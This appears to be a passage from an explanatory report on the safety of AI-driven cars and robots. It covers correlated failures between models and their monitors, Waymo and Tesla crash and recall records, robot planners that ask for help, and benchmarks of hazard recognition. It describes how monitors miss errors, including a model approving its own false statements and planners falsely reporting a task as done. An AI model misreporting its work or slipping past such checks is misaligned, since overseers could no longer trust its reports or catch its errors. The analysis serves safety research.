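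Remote assistance is too slow to prevent the crash, but it can help afterwards. Someone in a control centre can look at the camera images, confirm that the lorry has broken down and suggest a way round. If there isn't one, the car needs to reach a minimal risk condition, such as a stop on the hard shoulder. Staying in a live lane with the hazard lights on is a poor substitute.

Small changes can defeat these safeguards. If heavy rain prevents the lidar from detecting the lorry until it is 50 metres away, the car hits it at about 48 km/h. If the road is slippery and the car can brake at only 3 m/s², but the rule is still set for 6 m/s², the car hits the lorry at about 60 km/h. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the same camera software that misled the VLA, it approves the path and the car hits the lorry at 90 km/h.

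### When the checker fails with the model

Suppose a model makes a dangerous error once in 10,000 decisions, and a checker misses one error in 1,000. If the two fail independently, an error gets through once in 10 million decisions. But suppose 5% of the model's errors come from conditions that also defeat the checker, such as thick fog. Those errors alone get through once in 200,000 decisions, so the pair fails about 50 times as often.

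Reliability engineers call the shared fraction β. If *p* is the model's error rate and *m* is the checker's miss rate on the remaining errors, then

failure rate = *p* × [β + (1 − β) × *m*]

| Errors that also defeat the checker (β) | The pair fails once in |
|---|---|
| None | 10 million decisions |
| 0.1% | 5 million |
| 1% | 910,000 |
| 5% | 196,000 |
| 20% | 50,000 |

When β is 5%, making the checker ten times better at catching the other errors hardly helps, and the pair would still fail about once in 200,000 decisions. Halving β instead would nearly halve the failures.

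β is also hard to measure, because artificial errors may not include the conditions that defeat both components. Collecting the 3,000 or so real errors needed to show that β is below 0.1% would take 30 million decisions, which is as many as testing the pair directly.

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in a 1986 experiment. Students at two universities separately wrote 27 programs to the same specification, for a simplified missile-defence problem. The researchers ran every program on a million inputs. Each program was right more than 99% of the time, but at least two failed together on 1,255 inputs, far more than independent failures would produce. Some inputs were harder than others, and different programmers made mistakes on the same ones.

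Neural networks trained on similar recordings could easily make the same mistakes. If overturned lorries are rare in the training data, two networks may both miss one. Using sensors that rely on different physics makes shared failures less likely, though fog can impair both cameras and lidar. A monitor that checks only whether a space is occupied also helps, because it doesn't depend on training examples of overturned lorries.

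The overlap in errors is greatest when a model checks itself. In the *BetterCheck* experiment, GPT-4o approved 59% of its own false sentences about traffic scenes. With β at 0.59, a model that errs once in 10,000 decisions would miss its own error about once in 17,000. *Recent Advances in Autonomous Driving Safety* (Wang, Li and Zhao, 2026) includes written chains of reasoning among the guardrails for VLAs. These may help the model apply traffic rules correctly, but they are a weak defence when the model has overlooked an object, because the reasoning starts from the same mistaken view of the scene.

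### Errors that extra sensors don't correct

On the morning of 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus that had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. As a safeguard, the car sent a query to a remote assistance agent in Michigan to check whether this was a school bus with active signals, and the agent wrongly answered no. The car then drove past the bus, according to preliminary findings of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reported in Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026). Nobody was hurt.

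Waymo says an independent audit found that its remote assistance follows industry best practices. That is useful evidence about its procedures, but it doesn't show how often the agents' answers are right.

Other cars passed buses for a different reason. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Recalled After School Bus Violations* quotes the company's recall filing, which says the software could stop for a bus and then move on after determining that the car was blocking the bus or another priority vehicle. Waymo added that the sensors for detecting and avoiding people still worked fully. They might well have prevented a collision with a child, but they couldn't correct a bad decision about what the law requires. To catch that error, a monitor would have needed its own rule about school buses.

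Waymo's software showed a similar weakness on flooded roads. In April 2026, an empty Waymo car entered an impassable flooded section of a road with a 40 mph limit. Fox Business' *Waymo recalls massive autonomous fleet after incident flags major safety issue* reports that, on faster roads, the software could detect standing water and slow down without stopping.

A second car running the same software isn't an independent check either. On 5 November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into the same construction zone on a freeway south of San Francisco. The same mistake by three human drivers might suggest a problem with the road signs, but because these cars all ran the same program, the mistake could equally have come from the software.

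### Stopping is not always safe

A monitor that stops the car too readily creates a hazard. Suppose it checks the path ten times a second and raises a false alarm once in 10 million checks. Each car would make a needless emergency stop about every 278 hours, or 8,300 miles at 30 mph. A fleet of 3,000 cars driving 12 hours a day would make about 130 such stops daily. Requiring three alarms in a row would prevent many of them, but a car travelling at 90 km/h would go another 5 metres before it reacted.

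Rear-end crashes are the obvious concern with needless braking. Up to June 2026, Waymo's cars had 88 front-to-rear crashes with injuries, 48% fewer than the 169 expected of human drivers over the same distance. The reduction for crashes at intersections was 96%. Front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with about a sixth of those expected of human drivers. The published totals don't show which vehicle hit the other, but they suggest that any needless braking has not made these crashes more common than they are for human drivers.

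These figures leave out some of the harm a bad stop could cause. Waymo counts a crash only if something touches its car, so it would not count a collision between two vehicles behind a Waymo that stopped suddenly. The figures would also leave out a delay to an ambulance.

Stops are also more disruptive when many cars make them at once, because a whole fleet waiting for help can block a city. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo cars treated the dark traffic lights as four-way stops, which is the standard rule. Clusters of them then stood motionless at junctions, as Thubron describes in *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child near school*.

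In an earlier case, a Waymo car came to a road closure in San Francisco, pulled out of the traffic lane and stopped among the cones. Its only other route was a freeway, which Waymo's cars could use only with a human driver at the time. Other cars followed it into the closure, including five more Waymos, and the company needed up to half an hour to clear them, according to The San Francisco Standard's *Waymo, newly unleashed on freeways, causes chaos on 101 ramp* (2024).

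The worst known case involved Cruise, a rival that has since closed its robotaxi service. In October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which also hit her. The car stopped, then tried to pull over, dragging her about 6 metres. The software had misclassified the collision and responded in a way that is sensible after most minor ones. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits that month.

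### Waymo's safety record

By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver, in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same places, counting crashes regardless of who was at fault.

| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
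| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | −95% |

The last row corresponds to about 3 crashes, compared with about 58 expected for human drivers. Three is a small number, but chance is unlikely to explain the gap, and a standard calculation gives a reduction of about 85% to 99%. There were 7 crashes that injured pedestrians, compared with an expected 93.

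Waymo counts its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA. For human drivers, it uses police records from the same counties, leaves out freeways and gives more weight to the areas where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate because people don't report about 32% of injury crashes to the police. Even without this correction, the estimated reduction in injury crashes would be about 74%, instead of 82%.

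Waymo had 90% fewer injury crashes than human drivers in San Francisco but 65% fewer in Los Angeles, partly because the human rate in San Francisco is much higher. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that accidents involving Waymo cars in Los Angeles tripled in a year as the fleet grew, although Waymo's crash rate per mile is falling.

Waymo's researchers have published the method in peer-reviewed journals, including in a study of 56.7 million miles. Waymo reported 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections in that study, the same reduction as in the larger dataset. The reinsurer Swiss Re worked with Waymo on a separate comparison of insurance claims. Over 25 million miles, Waymo had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers overall and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars, so newer vehicles don't explain much of the difference. Waymo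 took part in all of these studies, but outsiders can download the data and repeat the crash analysis.

The human figures include drunk, tired and distracted drivers, so they don't show how Waymo compares with careful, sober drivers. Waymo says nobody has good enough mileage data on such drivers to calculate their crash rate. Analysts also point out that the cars travel only on urban roads that Waymo has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). The cities in the comparison also get little snow.

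The figures also don't show whether Waymo's cars kill fewer people. The cars have now driven more than the 250 million miles needed in the zero-death test, but Waymo doesn't report deaths separately and says it has too few miles to do so. The national rate implies about three deaths over that distance, so even one or two would be consistent with a rate no better than human drivers'.

The number of deaths also depends on which ones are counted. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a man in Dallas died in August 2026 after a car hit him and threw him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. He would be included in a count of all deaths in crashes involving Waymos, but probably not in a count of deaths that Waymo's software caused.

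### Recalls, investigations and a freeway ban

A low crash rate has not kept Waymo out of trouble with regulators. Its recalls are mostly software updates to cars it owns.

| Date | Problem | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | Most known violations came after the fix |
| May 2026 | Entering flooded roads | Interim update, with tighter limits in bad weather |
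| June 2026 | Entering closed freeway construction zones | Freeway service resumed in July, and similar incidents followed in November |
| November 2026 | Driving in closed freeway lanes | Waymo was still working on a fix |
| November 2026 | Responding to officers directing traffic | Waymo completed an update on 6 November |

Waymo's school-bus recall shows how hard it is to confirm a repair. Waymo finished the update on 17 November 2025, and its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, said the update had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses (KSAT, *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping*, 2025). A year later, NHTSA opened an inquiry into 2,895 vehicles because most of the incidents had happened after the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had received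 no citations since March 2026, which may mean later changes worked.

Waymo's freeway service followed a similar pattern. It began carrying passengers in November 2025 and paused in May 2026. Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* reports that NHTSA's recall document lists at least 13 cases of cars driving onto closed freeways, six in Phoenix and seven in San Francisco. Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* dates the restart to July.

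A day after the three cars entered the construction zone, another Waymo tried to pass highway patrol vehicles that were slowing traffic. On 11 November, California banned the company's driverless cars from state freeways. The state called them an "imminent hazard" because construction workers were present in the zones the cars had entered, according to The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways*. Waymo also stopped its freeway service in the rest of the country.

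Waymo says the freeway construction incidents caused no collisions or injuries, so the problem could not have shown up in a crash rate. Waymo's comparison with human drivers leaves out freeways anyway.

NHTSA and the NTSB are also investigating a January 2026 collision outside a school in Santa Monica. A child ran into the road from behind a tall vehicle, and a Waymo car braked from 17 mph to 6 mph before hitting her. She had minor injuries. Waymo says that, according to its peer-reviewed model, an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. The car probably reacted better than a person would have, but the comparison puts the human driver in the same situation, so it doesn't show whether a careful driver would have approached a school more slowly at drop-off time.

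### Tesla's robotaxis and other fleets

Tesla's record is harder to interpret because it mixes several kinds of driving. Some of its robotaxis run with nobody from the company on board, others carry a safety monitor, and customers' cars use software that the driver must supervise.

Tesla reports 3.1 million miles driven without an employee on board between 22 January and 18 October 2026, roughly a ninetieth of Waymo's total. It counts no injuries, airbag deployments or collisions with pedestrians or cyclists over that distance. Tesla Mag's *3,1 millions de miles sans conducteur et zéro blessé* explains that the injury count covers only crashes in which the robotaxi made first contact. It leaves out a crash in which another vehicle knocked an SUV into a stationary robotaxi and someone in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo counts injury crashes regardless of fault, so the companies' figures are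 not comparable.

Tesla estimates that human drivers would have caused 9.1 injury crashes over the same distance, so the fleet's count of zero is encouraging. But they would have hit only 0.52 pedestrians or cyclists. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have a 59% chance of hitting none, so the absence of such collisions is very weak evidence that this fleet is safer for pedestrians and cyclists.

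Tesla's cars have also been driving in fairly easy conditions. NHTSA's file on automated driving contains 43 Tesla robotaxi crash reports, with a median speed before the crash of 1 mph and a maximum of 29 mph, according to UA.News' *Tesla Cybercab involved in eight crashes in the US in two months*. Four of them involved the Cybercab, Tesla's car without a steering wheel or pedals. Test versions of the Cybercab with a driver on board had another four crashes in September, including one at 53 mph and two that caused minor injuries. Tesla withheld the descriptions of the four test crashes, so outsiders can't tell what the software did.

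Tesla's early robotaxi service in Austin had safety monitors on board and reported 14 crashes by January 2026, two of them with minor injuries, according to CBS News' *Tesla robotaxis involved in 14 crashes since launching in Austin, Texas*. In two crashes, a remote operator was driving. In one of these, the monitor on board asked for help, and the operator then drove the car over a kerb and into a metal fence, according to Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis*. Waymo's remote agents normally answer questions or give guidance and leave the driving to the software.

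Tesla also reports that cars using its supervised software had one crash for every 6.36 million miles, a figure that Fortune (2026) repeats. This figure measures the software and an attentive human together. The human corrects some of the software's errors before they cause a crash, so the figure cannot show how safe the software would be alone. In December 2026, Tesla claimed that its robotaxis had passed 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that it was unclear whether that total included supervised driving.

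Zoox, which belongs to Amazon, also runs cars without a steering wheel. In August 2026, NHTSA gave it an exemption that lets it charge for rides in Las Vegas, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tesla’s Cybercab launch triggers federal safety probe* (2026). The exemption is not evidence of a low crash rate. Waymo's cars have been compared with human drivers, but a similar comparison for Zoox is hard to find.

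### Is a better average enough?

Developers tend to judge safety by comparison with people. Waymo's co-chief executive Tekedra Mawakana called driverless technology "not perfection" but safer than human drivers, and said she believed society would accept a death caused by a robotaxi if companies were open about safety. Baron's *In US first, pioneering robotaxi company Waymo will take to freeways* also quotes California state senator Dave Cortese, who thought the company was "risking the ultimate tragedy" by expanding so fast.

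Philip Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University who led the writing of the UL 4600 safety standard, has long argued that being safer than human drivers on average is not enough. In his 2022 book *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, he also asks whether a vehicle drives negligently and whether it shifts risk onto vulnerable people. Waymo's figures for pedestrians are a good answer to the second concern. Its cars' failures to stop for school buses are harder to excuse, because a person who repeatedly did the same could lose their licence without having hit a child.

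Some supporters go further and argue that any rule that slows the spread of robotaxis leads to more deaths. Zipper (2026) challenges this. The argument depends on a low crash rate in a few cities carrying over to other places, and Waymo's experience on freeways suggests that this is far from guaranteed. Its engineers had expected construction work, police activity and the severity of crashes to be different on freeways, but the cars still had trouble with the first two.

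Companies also disagree about how much redundancy a car needs. Tesla relies on cameras, while Waymo adds lidar and radar. According to DSHR's Blog (2026), Waymo's other co-chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, argues that cameras alone can't match Waymo's results. The risk of shared failures gives his argument some support, since glare that misleads a camera-based model can also mislead a camera-based monitor. But comparing the two companies' crash records can't isolate the effect of their sensors, because their software, routes and speeds also differ.

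### How much is due to the language model?

Waymo's record is strong evidence that a driving system built largely from neural networks can be safer than the average human driver in mapped areas. It is much weaker evidence about language models, because Waymo uses its vision-language model for advice on unusual scenes and pools crash data from many software versions, including older ones.

The low crash rate would fit at least three explanations. The language model might rarely be wrong about the scenes it interprets. It might often be wrong, with lidar and the validation layer catching its errors. Or the car might use it so rarely that its errors hardly matter. A developer who planned to let a VLA choose the path could be reassured by the first explanation and perhaps the second, but not by the third.

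Crash reports aren't enough to distinguish between these possibilities, because they describe what the whole car did. Waymo could narrow them down by publishing how often the model misreads a scene, how often the validation layer blocks a path, and how many of the blocked paths resulted from a misreading.

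## Does the answer differ for robots?

Many robots can tolerate far more errors from a language model than a car can, because they move slowly and can safely stop and ask someone for help. A robot that hands things to a child can tolerate fewer errors than those robots, and a humanoid may fall over if someone cuts its power. Robots also have much less operating experience than cars, which makes their rare errors harder to measure.

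### Planners and movement models

A language model can act as a robot's planner, choosing each step while other software controls the movement. In simple systems, it picks from a fixed list of skills, such as "pick up" or "open drawer". Google DeepMind's planner, Gemini Robotics ER 2, can instead pass each step to a vision-language-action model (VLA), which outputs the movements (Hansen and Xu, 2026, *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*).

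Suppose someone asks a kitchen robot to wipe the table. Its planner might write "pick up the sponge" when there is no sponge, or call a skill the robot doesn't have. Ordinary software can catch the missing skill by checking a list of the robot's skills, but catching the missing sponge requires the robot to detect reliably what is in the kitchen.

The planner might also report that the table is clean when half of it is still dirty. Hansen and Xu call knowing when a task is done one of the hardest problems in robotics. In their test, ER 2 had to sort video frames by how much of a task was complete, in steps of 20%, and chose the right step 57.4% of the time. It did better at judging whether a task had succeeded. *Gemini Robotics 2* (Utomo, 2026), a software company's blog post that reproduces DeepMind's charts, lists its accuracy on video as 82.4%. That figure doesn't separate false reports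 of success from false reports of failure.

### A robot that asks which bowl

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, introduced KnowNo, a method that lets a planner ask a person when several next steps remain plausible. In one of their examples, someone tells a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, but there are two bowls on the counter, one plastic and one metal. KnowNo then works as follows:

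1. The language model receives a written description of the scene and suggests four possible next steps, labelled A to D. The software adds E, "an option not listed here".
2. The model answers a multiple-choice question about which step is right, and the software records the probability it gives to each letter.
3. The software keeps every option above a threshold, which it has set by conformal prediction on 400 example scenarios with known answers.
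4. If one option is left, the robot carries it out. If both bowls are left, it asks the person to choose. The person stops the robot if the right option is missing.

A task with several steps needs a different calibration, because each action changes what the robot faces next. Ren and colleagues therefore treated each whole task as one example and scored it by the lowest probability the model gave to any correct step.

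"Robots That Ask For Help" tested KnowNo on a robot arm that sorted toy food according to a person's partly unstated preferences, and on a mobile robot in an office kitchen.

| Test | Target | Right plan | Task completed | Asked for help | Completed without any help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting food | 75% | 76% | 74% | 58% of steps, 92% of trials | 38% |
| Office kitchen | 85% | 87% | 76% | 67% of trials | 51% |

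KnowNo met its targets for choosing the right plan. It asked for help 14 percentage points less often than a simpler rule that planned equally well, but it still asked very often. If a robot arm takes one step a minute, asks for help with 58% of its steps and gets each answer in ten seconds, one person could help about ten arms. That might suit a warehouse, but few people would want a home robot that needed help with nine tasks out of ten.

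In the kitchen, the share of tasks completed was 11 percentage points below the share planned correctly, because some movements failed, which the guarantee doesn't cover. The guarantee also assumes that the scene description is accurate and that the person always answers correctly. If the camera software reports a plastic bowl that isn't there, the planner may confidently choose it without asking.

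Google DeepMind has since included asking for help in ASIMOV-Agentic, a benchmark for planners that control vision-language-action models (VLAs). DeepMind's *Evals* lists three other abilities the benchmark tests: refusing tasks that break the robot's operating limits, stopping the robot in an emergency, and not giving the VLA tasks it probably can't do. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) introduces the benchmark but gives no scores, so it isn't evidence that newer planners ask for help at the right times.

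### Carrying an object that was never picked up

A vision-language-action model (VLA) may output only movements, with no sentence that someone could check. In *Sparse Feature Policy Unlearning Mitigates State Hallucination in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) studied what they call state hallucination: a robot closes its gripper in empty air, carries nothing across the table and then opens the gripper as if to put something down. They count an attempt as state hallucination if it includes any of these three actions, but they don't count a grasp that touches the object and slips.

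The researchers compared the models' internal activity in successful and failed attempts. They used a sparse autoencoder to find five features associated with hallucination and five associated with success, each tied to a part of the image such as the gripper. They then fine-tuned the models to reduce

loss = (average squared activity of the hallucination features) − λ × (average activity of the success features)

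where λ sets how much weight the success features get. The first average comes from failed attempts with hallucination, and the second from clean successes. The table shows results in simulation for two models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on different sets of pick-and-place tasks.

| Share of attempts | OpenVLA, before | After | π0.5, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any state hallucination | 70% | 44% | 40% | 22.9% |
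| Moved on with an empty gripper | 38% | 20% | 7.6% | 3.8% |
| Completed the task | 26% | 58% | 41.9% | 54.3% |

Fine-tuning reduced the average hallucination rate in simulation from 55.0% to 33.5%. In 50 trials on a real robot arm, failures with hallucination fell by 22 percentage points. This is good evidence that fine-tuning can reduce the problem, but a third of the simulated attempts still contained a hallucination. The models also kept an average of only 89% of the behaviour that had been right before.

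A cruder form of fine-tuning, which trained the models away from the actions in failed attempts, raised hallucination to 84% for OpenVLA and 60% for π0.5. OpenVLA also stopped completing any tasks.

Carrying on with an empty gripper is a clearer case of hallucination than closing the gripper in empty air, because the robot is acting as if the grasp had worked. A gripper that closes in empty air may just be badly aimed. The second row of the table is therefore the better measure of hallucination, and its figures are much lower. Robots can also recover from many of these errors. Before fine-tuning, OpenVLA hallucinated but still completed the task in 10% of its attempts.

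### Left, right or into the kitchen island

Some bad movements could remain even if a robot knew exactly where everything was. *Action Hallucination in Generative Vision-Language-Action Models* (Soh and Lim, 2026) gives the example of a robot that can pass a kitchen island on the left or the right. Many of these models start with random numbers and transform them smoothly into a movement. If some starting numbers lead left and others right, a smooth transformation must turn some of the numbers in between into movements that hit the island.

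Suppose the model draws a number *z* from a standard bell curve and moves the path 10*z* metres sideways, up to 1 metre either way. The island blocks every path within half a metre of the centre, so the robot hits it whenever *z* is between −0.05 and 0.05, which happens about 4% of the time. Making the transition sharper by moving the path 100*z* metres, with the same limit, lowers the rate to 0.4%, but no finite multiplier lowers it to zero.

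Soh and Lim point out that more data would not solve this, but a different design could. The planner could choose left or right before the VLA generates the path, or the robot could always go left. The theorem gives no useful minimum error rate for real robots, because the rate depends on how sharp the transition is. A separate collision check could reject the remaining bad paths, and a robot in a kitchen usually has time to generate another path.

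### Recognizing a hazard

A robot that avoids collisions can still cause harm, for example by handing a child a hot drink. Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, tested whether models understand such hazards, using 319 written scenarios and 287 generated videos based on US hospital injury records. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, also includes 164 images, each paired with a limit on what the robot can do, such as being unable to lift anything over 20 kg. The model has to point to objects the robot can safely handle, and it fails if any point lands on a forbidden one.

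GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 identified the likely injury in 92.3% of the written scenarios on average. On video, accuracy was 40% lower for GPT-5 and 27% lower for Opus 4.1. On the images, the models tested broke the stated limit 38.6% to 75% of the time. Evidently, a model that can identify heavy objects as dangerous in text may still fail to recognize one in a picture.

Fine-tuning helped here too. The researchers trained a Gemini robotics model on 200 more images, first with worked examples of checking each object against the limit, then with reinforcement learning that penalized pointing at a forbidden object. The fine-tuned model broke the limits less often than any of the other models. However, the training images came from the same process as the test images, so the gain may be smaller in a real home.

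These models date from September 2025, and newer ones seem much better. In the charts that Utomo reproduces, ER 2 scored 97.9% for following safety instructions, compared with 47.2% for its predecessor, ER 1.6. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5, a general model, scored 95.9%, so a high score may not require training for robotics. ER 2 had a larger lead over Opus 5 in detecting people within a metre, scoring 93.0% compared with 77.1%.

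Other tests suggest that a model can get better at planning without getting much safer. *SafeAgentBench* (2024) found that a stronger language model improved a simulated robot's plans but barely improved its awareness of hazards. In *Butter-Bench* (2025), Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues at Andon Labs tested language models as planners for a robot doing practical tasks. The best models scored 40%, while people averaged 95%. Fine-tuning models to reason about the physical world did not improve their scores.

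A robot can also finish its task but strike a person nearby, an example given in *ForesightSafety-VLA* (2026), which covers 13 kinds of hazard. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) tested 24 VLAs in simulation and found that success rates hide unsafe movements. It also measures how serious a violation is. If the limit on contact force is 200 newtons, a pass-or-fail test treats 201 newtons the same as 500 newtons, although 500 newtons could do far more harm.

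### An arm, a home robot and a humanoid

The harm a machine can do in a collision depends heavily on its kinetic energy, ½*mv*². The masses and speeds used for this table are illustrative.

| Machine | Energy of motion | Is it safe to cut the power? | Surroundings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse arm, 20 kg moving at 0.25 m/s | 0.6 joules | Usually | Much the same every day |
| Home robot, 50 kg at 0.5 m/s | 6 joules | Usually, unless it is holding something dangerous | Different in every home |
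| Humanoid, 70 kg at 1 m/s | 35 joules walking, about 550 in a fall | No | Often varied |
| Car, 1,500 kg at 54 km/h | 169,000 joules | No, it needs a controlled stop | Varied, but with lanes, signs and traffic rules |

The slow arm can tolerate the most errors. If its model has low confidence or a monitor detects a problem, the arm can stop within a few centimetres and wait. Training a model to abstain therefore suits this robot much better than a moving car. The arm still needs protection against trapping someone's hand, because stopping may not release it.

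A home robot may have little energy of its own, but near a child it can pour boiling water or leave a knife within reach. Suppose 100,000 home robots each serve one hot drink a day, and their models wrongly classify handing the drink to a child as safe once in every million drinks. This error would occur about 37 times a year. Showing that the rate is below one in a million would take about 3 million independent cases without an error, or about 82 years of testing with 100 robots at one drink a day.

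Cutting a humanoid's power can be more dangerous than letting it move. If its centre of mass drops 0.8 metres in a fall, the fall releases about 16 times the kinetic energy it had while walking. A safe stop might mean putting down what it is holding and then crouching, so software has to keep it balanced throughout. SiliconANGLE reports that Gemini Robotics 2, DeepMind's newest VLA, controls a humanoid's whole body and can shift its centre of gravity to make falls less likely. But if the same model chose the task and kept the robot upright, a monitor could not switch the model off after an error without risking a fall. The robot would need a separate balance controller, much as a car needs a second planner.

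The safety evidence is also better for driverless cars than for home robots. Waymo can compare hundreds of millions of driverless miles with police crash records. Developers of home robots have no similar human error rate to compare with, because hospital records show how people get hurt at home but not how many mistakes they make per thousand drinks served. DeepMind can adapt its smaller VLA to a new two-armed robot with fewer than 200 examples, according to Parada, but measuring rare errors would take far more.

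### What the robot standards cover

Robot safety standards mostly limit what the machine can physically do, whatever program controls it. ISO 10218 requires a hazard assessment and protective measures, such as emergency stops, for industrial robots. ISO/TS 15066 adds guidance for robots that share a space with people. A robot can slow down and stop as someone approaches, or its force can be kept low enough that contact doesn't injure them. The force limits come from research on pain in adults, so they don't establish what is safe for a child. ISO 13482 covers personal care robots, including mobile ones that help in the home.

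A developer can meet many of these requirements without proving that the language model is reliable. A laser scanner and a separate safety controller can stop a robot arm near a person even if the planner reports an empty room. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device Model Card* likewise advises developers to pair the VLA with safety-critical controllers that prevent collisions and limit force.

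Using the language model itself to detect people would be much harder to justify. ISO 13849-1 grades safety functions by reliability, and level d, which is common for industrial robots, allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. If a model missed 7% of the people who approached, and someone approached ten times an hour, it would miss a person about every hour and a half. ER 2's benchmark score of 93.0% doesn't establish its miss rate in use, but it falls far short of showing that it meets level d. The model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), prohibits its use in safety-critical work, including transportation.

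The standards are weakest where the danger comes from a bad decision rather than a forceful movement. A robot could stay within every speed and force limit and still put a metal bowl in the microwave. An engineer can check a conventional robot's fixed program for such mistakes, but a learned planner can produce a new plan for every request. *ARC* (2026), which proposes its own certification scheme, argues that even ASIMOV-Agentic tests only the model's behaviour and does not certify the whole system or specify what a particular robot may do at a particular site.

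Conventional emergency stops also don't suit humanoids, because they are designed for machines that stay in place without power, and a humanoid may fall over. ISO has begun work on a separate standard, ISO 25785-1, for robots that need active control to stay upright.
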